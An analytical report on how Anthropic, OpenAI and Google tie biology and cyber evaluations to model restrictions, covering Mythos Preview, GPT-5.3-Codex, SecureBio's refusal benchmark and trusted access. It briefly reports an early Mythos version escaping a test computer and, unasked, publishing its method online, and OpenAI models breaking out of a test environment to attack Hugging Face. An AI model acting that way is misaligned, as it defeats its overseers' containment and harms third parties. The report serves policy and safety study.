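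Anthropic relied on other evidence for that. It asked each model to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a $10,000 budget. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. One run stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and produced 17 unranked designs. The other produced no designs, and no output at all in its last eight hours. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 gets stuck checking its own work, which would make it a poor substitute for an expert on long, open-ended projects.

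This test is more realistic than an exam, and it concerns the kind of ability that CB-2 describes. But it consisted of three runs, one of them with Mythos 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not repeated the experiment at scale. A longer version of the RNA task, in which the models could learn from earlier graded attempts, provides some support. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 on all but one measure.

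Anthropic's reasoning was also partly circular. It ran no expert red-teaming or uplift trials on Opus 5 because it had concluded that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of Mythos 5. But the concerns about Mythos 5 had come from those same methods, as its automated scores alone had not looked very different from its predecessor's. Repeating the crop exercise with Opus 5 would have been a much better check than running a few more automated tests.

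The commentator thezvi suggests in *Claude Opus 5* that there may be a simpler reason why the model was weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, which is partly that Anthropic avoided relevant training. Anthropic confirms that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but its biological assessment includes no comparable statement about biology.

The decision about Opus 5 also affects what the restriction on Fable 5 achieves. Since the summer, the biology questions that Fable 5 hands off have been answered by Opus 5, whose automated test scores are much the same as Fable 5's. If Anthropic is right that those tests miss the ability to see a long project through, this fallback still withholds an important capability; otherwise, it inconveniences biologists and protects very little.

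By Anthropic's own reasoning about Opus 5, Opus 5.5 should have had the wide safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the model on 22 September as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards on a 24-hour protein-design test, against 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives no margins of error, so the difference may not mean much. But long protein-design work is what had separated Opus 5 from Mythos 5 in July, and Opus 5.5 had at least caught up with the Mythos line.

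Opus 5.5 probably had broader biology safeguards than Opus 5. Anthropic said that it came with "the safeguards we've developed for our most capable models", but this could refer to cybersecurity alone, because Opus 5 had cyber safeguards much like Fable 5's and only narrow biological ones. The table of results that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2 is stronger evidence. Scores for Opus 5.5 are with safeguards on unless marked otherwise, and the protein-design score is marked "without safeguards". The narrow classifiers would have been unlikely to interfere with ordinary protein design, which Fable 5 had been passing to Opus 5 to answer, so the label suggests that the public version of Opus 5.5 restricts such work. However, neither the announcement nor the table names the biology classifiers, and Anthropic may have turned off every safeguard for the test.

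There is no such doubt about Mythos 5.1. Vetted users get it with looser safeguards, while the public gets Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said would keep sending questions about life-science research to its Opus models. If Opus 5.5 had only narrow safeguards, Anthropic was selling everyone a model that designed proteins at least as well as one it reserved for vetted researchers, and it would be hard to argue that measured ability set the restrictions. If Opus 5.5 had wide safeguards, Anthropic had extended the restrictions to a cheaper product line when a model there showed similar ability. That would be better evidence that evaluations influence restrictions than anything in the Fable line, where every model is both highly capable and Anthropic's premium product.

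Anthropic has not tightened restrictions within the Fable line as the models' abilities have grown. Expert biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to or weaker than Mythos 5, but Anthropic found modest gains overall and kept the same wide safeguards. Mythos 5.2 then reached 85.1% on protein design, and Anthropic again reserved its full biological abilities for vetted users. This pattern would be expected if restrictions depended on capability thresholds, because once a model passed the threshold for research biology, further gains would change nothing until the next one. It would also be expected if Anthropic were simply keeping its existing safeguards by default. A public Fable model that Anthropic had tested, found weaker in biology and released with narrow safeguards would distinguish between these explanations, but there has not been one so far.

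## Cyber evaluations: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.3-Codex

Cyberattacks are much easier to test than biological ones, because a tester can let the model carry one out. The tester copies a company's network onto isolated servers, tells the model to break in and sees whether it succeeds. A program can usually check the result, and an attempt takes hours or days. In biology, Anthropic says that hands-on laboratory knowledge, practical constraints and the difficulty of getting materials still make it hard to translate a model's measured help into real danger.

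In early 2026, two developers had strong cyber results and made very different release decisions. OpenAI sold GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the public in February, even though it was treating the model as over its cyber threshold. Anthropic, whose policy contained no cyber threshold, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April.

### What Mythos Preview could do

The standard cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 such challenges from a public benchmark, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts, so the benchmark could no longer measure the model's full ability. On a harder benchmark of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for its predecessor, Claude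 Opus 4.6.

A test on the Firefox browser separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6 more clearly. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in Firefox 147, but the model turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from 50 types of crash, with five attempts at each, and gave full marks only if the model got its own code to run. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. Nearly all its successes relied on the same two bugs, but it stayed well ahead when Anthropic removed them. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code, so a success was only one part of an attack. Mozilla had also already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox.

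Anthropic also tested the model on current software, which measures real-world capability more directly than any biological evaluation does. With little human guidance, the model found zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in major operating systems and browsers, and it turned many of the flaws it found into working attacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran separate tests of Mythos Preview, which matters because Anthropic's own tests would be weak support for its own decision. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, and it estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do so. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete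 all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of industrial control systems. A month later, a newer version completed the corporate network simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

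### No rule required it

Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The first early version of Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. The timing does not affect this point, because neither version 3.0 nor the previous version had a cyber threshold.

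Anthropic's assessment of biological risk did not require it to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it sold the model to everyone. It also did not cite its separate Frontier Compliance Framework when it explained the restriction.

Anthropic said its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview was "largely" due to the model's cyber abilities, so it may have had other reasons. The system card describes at least one possible reason. In a test, researchers asked an early version to escape from a secure computer and send a message to the person running the test. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic does not give this as a reason for withholding the model, and it improved the training before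 the final version.

The trigger reading of "drive" therefore fails for Mythos Preview, since there was no rule to trigger. The input reading does much better here than it did for Fable 5's biology restrictions, because Anthropic had sold Opus 4.6 to the public but withheld the next model, Mythos Preview, after it got much stronger cyber results. However, Mythos Preview was better at most things, not only at hacking, so the pattern would look the same if Anthropic had held back its best model for some other reason.

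### Who got access

Anthropic offered the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners: three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware companies (NVIDIA, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

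The idea was to give the maintainers of widely used software time to find its flaws, in case other developers soon have models this good at hacking. This works only if the maintainers also repair the flaws in time, and it does little for organisations that are slow to install the repairs.

The partners' terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their use with classifiers but did not block anything, because blocking would stop defenders from testing whether a flaw is exploitable. It planned to block clearly prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms, in future public models with strong cyber abilities. In most cases, it also planned to block riskier work with legitimate purposes in those models, such as writing exploits.

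These terms fit the stated concern well. They would also suit a company courting large customers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. But many of the partners are also among the organisations behind the world's critical software, so the choice of partners is weak evidence about Anthropic's motive.

### The cost of serving the model

Some sceptics think Anthropic withheld the model because it was too expensive to run. Their main evidence is a draft announcement that leaked through human error before the launch and reportedly described Mythos as very costly to serve. It also contained a warning, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that Mythos "presages an upcoming wave of models" whose ability to exploit flaws would far outpace defenders. The draft gives some support to both the cost and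 the security explanations. It also shows that Anthropic had the security explanation ready before the launch, although a draft announcement is still publicity material.

The published prices are firmer evidence. Participants in Project Glasswing paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public two months later, it charged $10 and $50 (Quartz, 2026). Mythos Preview's price was two and a half times as high, which suggests that it was expensive to run, although prices also reflect what customers are willing to pay.

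High costs are normally a reason to charge a lot, though, and Anthropic was already doing that. The cost explanation is more plausible as a claim about capacity. Anthropic has a limited number of chips, and it would have had to ration Mythos Preview if public demand had exceeded what they could supply. The $100 million in usage credits is only slight evidence against this. At the launch price, the credits buy 800 billion output tokens, which would be an odd amount for a company very short of computing power to give away. But some fifty organisations would still use much less than the general public.

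Later prices fit the cost explanation less well. Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's cyber blocks, cost the same as Fable 5 in June, according to Fortune (2026), yet Anthropic still reserved it for selected users. Anthropic now charges $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2 and still limits it to vetted security teams and life scientists. If cost had been the main reason for limiting access, Anthropic should have lifted the restriction once the price fell below that of a model it had sold to everyone. Instead, it opened the model to the public with the dangerous cyber uses blocked.

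Cost could still help explain why the public got no access in April, not even to a filtered version. Anthropic says the safeguards for a general release were not ready. A June release is consistent with both falling costs and finished safeguards, and we would need internal records on capacity to tell how much each contributed.

A high price would not have been an adequate safeguard. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated network. Even if all were output tokens, an attempt would have cost $12,500 at the launch price. Three of ten attempts succeeded, so each success would have cost at most about $42,000, which a criminal gang could afford. Anthropic therefore had a good security reason to restrict access, whether or not it was also short of chips.

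### The charge of marketing

Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Jowers (2026), writing for Airbus's security business in *Mythos or mirage*, described the reception of Mythos Preview as "the usual industry fanfare" and urged security teams to look past the marketing. But Jowers was mainly warning them about the operational liabilities of using such a model. The model could be dangerous in the hands of attackers even if Anthropic oversold it to defenders.

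The precedent usually cited is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 and that turned out to be harmless. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi accepts Anthropic's reason for restricting access, arguing that OpenAI acted on a general worry about a technology it did not yet understand, whereas releasing Mythos Preview would have given attackers usable flaws in nearly all the world's software. That claim goes further than the AI Security Institute's findings, which cover only weakly defended networks. Still, the institute's tests are the best answer to the charge that the restriction was marketing, because Anthropic did not control the results. They establish that the danger was real, though Anthropic could still have benefited from the publicity.

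### Why OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "High"

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was over this threshold but could not rule it out. The company had reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent's capability in biology.

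GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to pass the warning levels the company had set on all three of its tests. On professional capture-the-flag challenges, it matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The clearest gain was on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. OpenAI counted a scenario as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

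The classification may have depended on a small difference in test results. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High on consistency, which the web-application test is meant to measure. If that test was decisive, the warning level lay between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between the models amounts to about three runs out of 102.

Irregular, an outside security company, also got mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the two scored about the same on finding flaws and evading detection. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage scenarios.

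OpenAI could test attacks directly, but it still had the same kind of doubt that developers have about biology, because its threshold refers to hardened targets and its simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and stop an attack. A direct test is much less conclusive when it leaves out something the threshold describes. OpenAI could reduce this doubt by building better-defended test networks, as the AI Security Institute plans to do, but there is no equivalent step in biology.

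### What the classification changed

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful requests and added a fast classifier and a slower monitor like the ones it had built for biology. It sent some high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Logged-in users had the advanced cyber abilities by default, but those who used the riskier ones often had to verify their identity through a trusted access programme. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, according to Fortune (2026).

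The classification therefore led to restrictions, although OpenAI had begun testing the monitoring system on an earlier model in December 2025. The restrictions were also fairly weak. Hired testers found six universal jailbreaks of the slower monitor in 1,375 hours, and the UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the hired testers' jailbreaks and to fix them later. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, it had patched every universal jailbreak that the institute found.

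OpenAI had a reason to be more lenient about cyber. Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, and OpenAI wanted defenders to get them quickly. A single jailbreak also probably matters less when the attacker needs sustained help with a long campaign and OpenAI can ban the account partway through. But as a result, "High" stands for quite different levels of restriction in the two fields.

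Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without a threshold, while OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex on general sale even though it had crossed one. Crossing a threshold was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the strictest restriction. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even after rating it "critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The framework allows such a release if OpenAI judges its safeguards adequate.

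Measured ability explains the difference between the two decisions better than the thresholds do. The AI Security Institute ran both models on its simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 came second with 16, so GPT-5.3-Codex averaged at most 16. The more capable model was therefore also the one with stricter limits on access. But with only two models, each from a different company, the difference could equally reflect how much risk each company accepts.

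### Did OpenAI break its own rule?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. Unlike the filters for customers, these safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from doing things like deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The framework appeared to require them for any model with High cyber capability that OpenAI used internally, because a model that is good at hacking could more easily get around the company's controls. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

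OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

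OpenAI's factual claim is also open to doubt. It acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. In the same system card, it described the model's performance on the simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. None of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy. But OpenAI took precautions when it could not rule out High cyber capability, and it did not apply the same reasoning to autonomy. Doing so would have been awkward, because OpenAI conceded that its internal monitoring would not have met the stricter requirement.

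The critics' worry turned out to be justified, though with other models. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got onto the internet. California alleges that hundreds of AI agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. Cyberattacks are easy to test directly, but a badly contained test can become a real attack. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls and began preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

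As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ruled on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year, and OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in August into the Hugging Face incident rather than the complaint, and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

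California sued OpenAI in November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, so a court may eventually have to decide how closely a developer must follow such policies. But the case concerns how OpenAI tested its experimental models, and a judgment could well leave open whether OpenAI was entitled to release GPT-5.3-Codex.

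## Comparing developers: similar ability, different restrictions

The biology data cover many more models than the two in the cyber cases. SecureBio, which wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, publishes biology scores for models from nine companies and has measured how often many of those models refuse dangerous requests. If test results alone drove restrictions, models with similar virology scores should refuse about equally often.

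Two companies could restrict equally capable models differently even if each faithfully acts on its own evaluation results, because one set a lower threshold or worries about a different kind of attacker. The comparison can only test whether a given score leads to much the same restriction at different companies.

### How BioTIER measures refusals

BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal benchmark, has 542 prompts, which fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review. The highest-risk tier has 249 prompts on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and SecureBio thinks models should refuse these for everyone. Another 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse, and SecureBio would have models answer these only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless and models should always answer them, although many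 are deliberately borderline, such as general questions about biosafety.

For *BioTIER*, SecureBio's researchers tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026, giving each model every prompt ten times. They counted a response as a refusal if the developer's filter blocked it, or if the model declined or gave only generic information. They counted a substantive response as an answer even if it included warnings.

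On the two riskier tiers, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for an open-weight DeepSeek model to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models differed much less on the harmless prompts. Most answered more than 98% of them, while Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, mainly because it refused borderline questions.

The benchmark does not grade the answers, so a model that answers a dangerous question wrongly is rated as permissive as one that answers it well. It also leaves out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English. The refusal score therefore measures how a company treats a member of the public who simply asks, which is roughly the right measure for this comparison. It cannot capture restrictions on models the company never released.

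A high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses indiscriminately. *RefusalBench* (2026), a similar test of 19 models, has 141 main prompts and a separate set of 15 that any well-behaved model should refuse. BioTIER's harmless tier helps guard against the same misreading by including prompts that a model should answer.

### Scores and refusals compared

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the virology test and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a third-party compilation, lists scores for several other 2025 models. The table shows these scores beside the refusal rates SecureBio measured in 2026.

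| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | Just over 90% |
| o3 | 44% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% | Just over 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | Just over 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | About 9–12% |
| o4-mini | 37% | 72.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored within three points of one another in virology, a difference too small to mean much. Yet Sonnet 4.5 refused about 90% of dangerous requests, o4-mini about 70% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 10%. The two OpenAI models differed by seven points in virology but by less than one point in refusal rate. In this small group, which developer made a model predicts its refusal rate far better than its virology score does.

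Other differences between models, such as age, could produce a pattern like this. The 52 models include some from 2022, before companies had built safeguards of this kind, and newer generations usually refuse more. OpenAI's GPT-4 series refused roughly 11–26% of the dangerous requests, and the GPT-5 series refused roughly 47–73%. But the six models in the table all came out between April and November 2025, so age probably explains little of the gap between them.

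Model size also matters. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of dangerous requests and the smaller GPT-5 mini 46.9%, although GPT-5 nano, which is smaller still, refused 59.6%. The effect of size may be partly an effect of evaluations, since a company has less reason to restrict a model it has found less capable. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on the same day in May 2025. Sonnet 4, which had Anthropic's ordinary safeguards, refused 28.1% of the requests, while Opus 4, which was released under ASL-3, refused just over 90%. A company's classification of its own models can therefore make a large difference, even if another company would have classified a model with the same score differently.

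Open-weight models are a separate problem for the comparison, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifiers. None of the open-weight models in SecureBio's study refused half of the dangerous requests. In November, Reflection AI reported that its open-weight model Beam refused 64.6% of them, second among 13 models, while answering 97.2% of the harmless prompts. Reflection had rated Beam's biological risk only "Limited", so it did not train the model to refuse because of an alarming result.

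All six models in the table have closed weights, and most were among their developers' larger models, so these confounds don't remove the gap. A better explanation for part of it is that the companies want to stop different things. SecureBio found that Claude models more often refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones, whereas recent OpenAI and Google models mainly refused practical ones. When SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts found that the model tended to discuss dual-use research at a high level and withhold practical instructions. They thought this would probably limit how much the model helped novices, but that experienced people could still benefit. This fits OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices.

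It does not explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly everything. Anthropic's later concern about expert attackers is not the reason for the conceptual refusals either, because the newest Claude model in the study, Opus 4.8, had only the narrow classifiers.

Nearly all the companies also missed the same topic, a theme in the highest-risk tier that SecureBio does not name. Most models answered every prompt on it, and it accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most restrictive models answered. The most likely reason is that classifiers and refusal training cover only the topics a company thought to include, so a model will answer prompts on a topic that was left out, however worrying its test scores were.

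A company may also restrict less because dangerous information is available elsewhere. The least restrictive model in the study answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by about four months, which is probably an underestimate because companies withhold some of their best models. If a company thinks an attacker it refuses would just use another model, it could reasonably decide to restrict little despite a high score. Its restrictions would then depend on what rivals had released as well as on its own tests.

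### When refusals change after release

Which developer's model refuses more dangerous requests can change within weeks. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology test, beating every human expert who had taken it, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Based on SecureBio's first BioTIER runs on the released models, OpenAI looked more cautious than Google in May. GPT-5.5 had refused 67.2% of the dangerous requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.5%. On 2 July, with the same prompts and grading, the order was reversed, with GPT-5.5 refusing 52.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.5%.

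xAI's Grok 4.20 also fell, from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, such shifts are evidence that companies modify their filters after release. In Gemini's case this is fairly plain. At first the model itself had made every refusal, but by July a filter made almost all of them. Google had been changing its mental-health safeguards in the same period, so the biology filter may have been part of a wider overhaul.

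These changes are hard to attribute to dangerous-capability evaluations. A model's underlying abilities stay the same after release unless the company quietly replaces the model. The company may have learned more about those abilities, or about how well its filter worked, but SecureBio mentions no new capability result behind any of the changes.

SecureBio began regular tracking in the autumn. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts (about 54) on 29 October and 56.7% (about 82) a week later, on 5 November. The model's refusal rate for dangerous requests stayed close to 99%.

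A change to Anthropic's classifiers almost certainly caused the rise. SecureBio traced it to fewer blocks by the filter, not to a change in the model's own responses. On 9 November, in the system card for its 5.2 models, Anthropic stated that it had "continued to reduce false positives" since releasing Claude Fable 5.1, extending work it had announced for Fable 5 in August. The relevant measurement was how often the classifier blocked harmless questions, and Anthropic could answer more of them without finding Opus 5.5 any less dangerous.

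The low starting figure reflects how broadly Anthropic had restricted the model. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic confirms that the model has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and describes its chemical and biological results as only modestly different from those of Claude Mythos 5.1. Within Anthropic, then, a similar result led to a similar restriction, even in a cheaper product line.

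At xAI, the tracking found that Grok 4.7's refusal rate for dangerous requests fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later, again because the filter blocked less. xAI says it tests biological capability before releasing a model, but a test before release does not explain a change several weeks after release.

### The correction to GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside testers rarely get to publish both a problem and the developer's correction. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) documents and dates both for OpenAI's latest flagship model.

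On 26 October 2026, SecureBio got access to several variants of the trained model with different safeguards. In one, OpenAI had switched off the biology classifiers to let testers see how the model behaved without them. On a task about getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening, this variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models tested in the same way had refused all of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warned that such help could still transfer to harmful sequences.

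SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated launch configurations on 6 November. The corrected variant refused every request, even without the classifiers. SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

This is good evidence that a test result changed a safeguard. The testers ran the same task before and after they reported the problem, and only the corrected variant refused. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review on the thezvi blog (Mowshowitz, 2026), summarises OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after seeing them become easier to jailbreak. The main doubt is therefore whether OpenAI was already working on the refusals before SecureBio reported back, but in either case a test prompted the work.

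But the result did not limit anyone's access to the model, which OpenAI still released to the public. The classifiers had always blocked the task in every variant with the full production safeguards, so an ordinary user would have noticed no difference on this task between the faulty version and the corrected one. The correction added a second layer of protection, which matters if someone gets past the classifiers or if OpenAI turns them off for a vetted user.

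SecureBio also found a missing refusal but saw no distinct step up in biological ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and level with Claude Opus 5.5. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens and did worse on two other biology tests. On the screening task, a version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again treated the model as High in biology.

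OpenAI's newer biology tests could not easily have triggered a restriction anyway. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. In another exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to try to get dangerous ideas from an unrestricted version of the model. They concluded that it was weak at combining known concepts into new threats. Their opinion may well have supported the decision to stay at High, but the exercise produced no score that an outsider could compare with a threshold.

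### Two releases in August 2025

Evaluations can also lead a company to release a model it might otherwise have held back. OpenAI and Google faced this decision within a week of each other in August 2025.

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. It had postponed the release in July, saying it needed more time for safety tests. Because a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, OpenAI tested what an attacker might turn the model into. It trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI reported that even this version did not reach High in either field. It also found that existing open-weight models came close to the altered model on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little to what was freely available.

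The first finding probably mattered a great deal. It is hard to see what safeguards would be adequate for a model rated High that anyone can alter, so a worse result should have stopped the release or at least forced OpenAI to explain its decision. The second finding concerns marginal risk, so it depends on what rivals had already published.

The weak point is the comparison with o3. OpenAI based its conclusion partly on the altered model generally doing worse than o3, which it classed below High. But less than three weeks earlier, it had treated ChatGPT agent as High, although the agent scored much like o3 on OpenAI's own biology tests. Being weaker than a borderline model is only modestly reassuring. One would expect OpenAI to be more cautious about weights it could never take back than about a product it could modify at any time. In OpenAI's favour, the altered model was a deliberately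 severe test, and outside experts reviewed the method.

On 1 August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer before answering. Google DeepMind reported that the model had reached the early-warning alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company can still release a model that reaches this alert, so it added precautionary safeguards and offered the model to subscribers on its most expensive plan. The high price kept most people from using the model, but it would probably have been expensive even without the alert because it uses a lot of computing power.

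OpenAI and Google both released their models after getting different test results. OpenAI published its model's weights after a result below its threshold, while Google kept its model on its own servers after a result above a warning level. The more worrying result went with the tighter control, although Google had no evident plan to publish Deep Think's weights anyway.

Since then, OpenAI has continued to treat its flagship models as High in biology. On SecureBio's benchmark, gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of dangerous requests and gpt-oss-20b refused 37.1%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol at 66%. OpenAI hosts that model itself and first offered it to a limited set of trusted organisations in June 2026. It scored about 54% on the virology test and answered 99% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's biggest recent changes have concerned cyberattacks.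 It reported that it had paused a large training run until new safety and security requirements were in place, and that GPT-6 Astra needed stronger protection against cyber abuse before release.

Google DeepMind handled the later alert for Gemini 3 Pro the same way as Deep Think's. Google's models have also become much more restrictive. In SecureBio's study, the Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9–12% of dangerous requests, and the Gemini 3 models refused about 45–54% when first tested. This increase fits the idea that the alerts prompted Google to strengthen its safeguards. But the filter that raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate to 73.5% arrived after the model was on sale, and Google had placed the model below its critical level for such weapons.

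## Trusted access for biologists: safeguard and product at once

SecureBio's refusal rates measure how often models refuse users whom the developer hasn't vetted. Vetted biologists may get quite different answers, either from the same model with fewer safeguards or from a separate model that the public can't use. OpenAI began offering biologists trusted access in April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, and Anthropic had enrolled the first scientists in its own programme by late August. Vetting keeps a dangerous ability away from most people who might abuse it. But a company selling expensive software to drug firms would also want to know who its customers are and sign contracts with them, so parts of these programmes would exist even if nobody were worried about weapons.

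### From application to monitoring

Scientists can use GPT-Rosalind only through an organisation that OpenAI has approved. According to OpenAI's customer help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an authorised representative must apply, verify the organisation, and describe the research and intended use. *Request access*, OpenAI's form for the research preview, also required a government ID check and basic business information. If OpenAI approves the application, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and price, then decides which staff may use the model.

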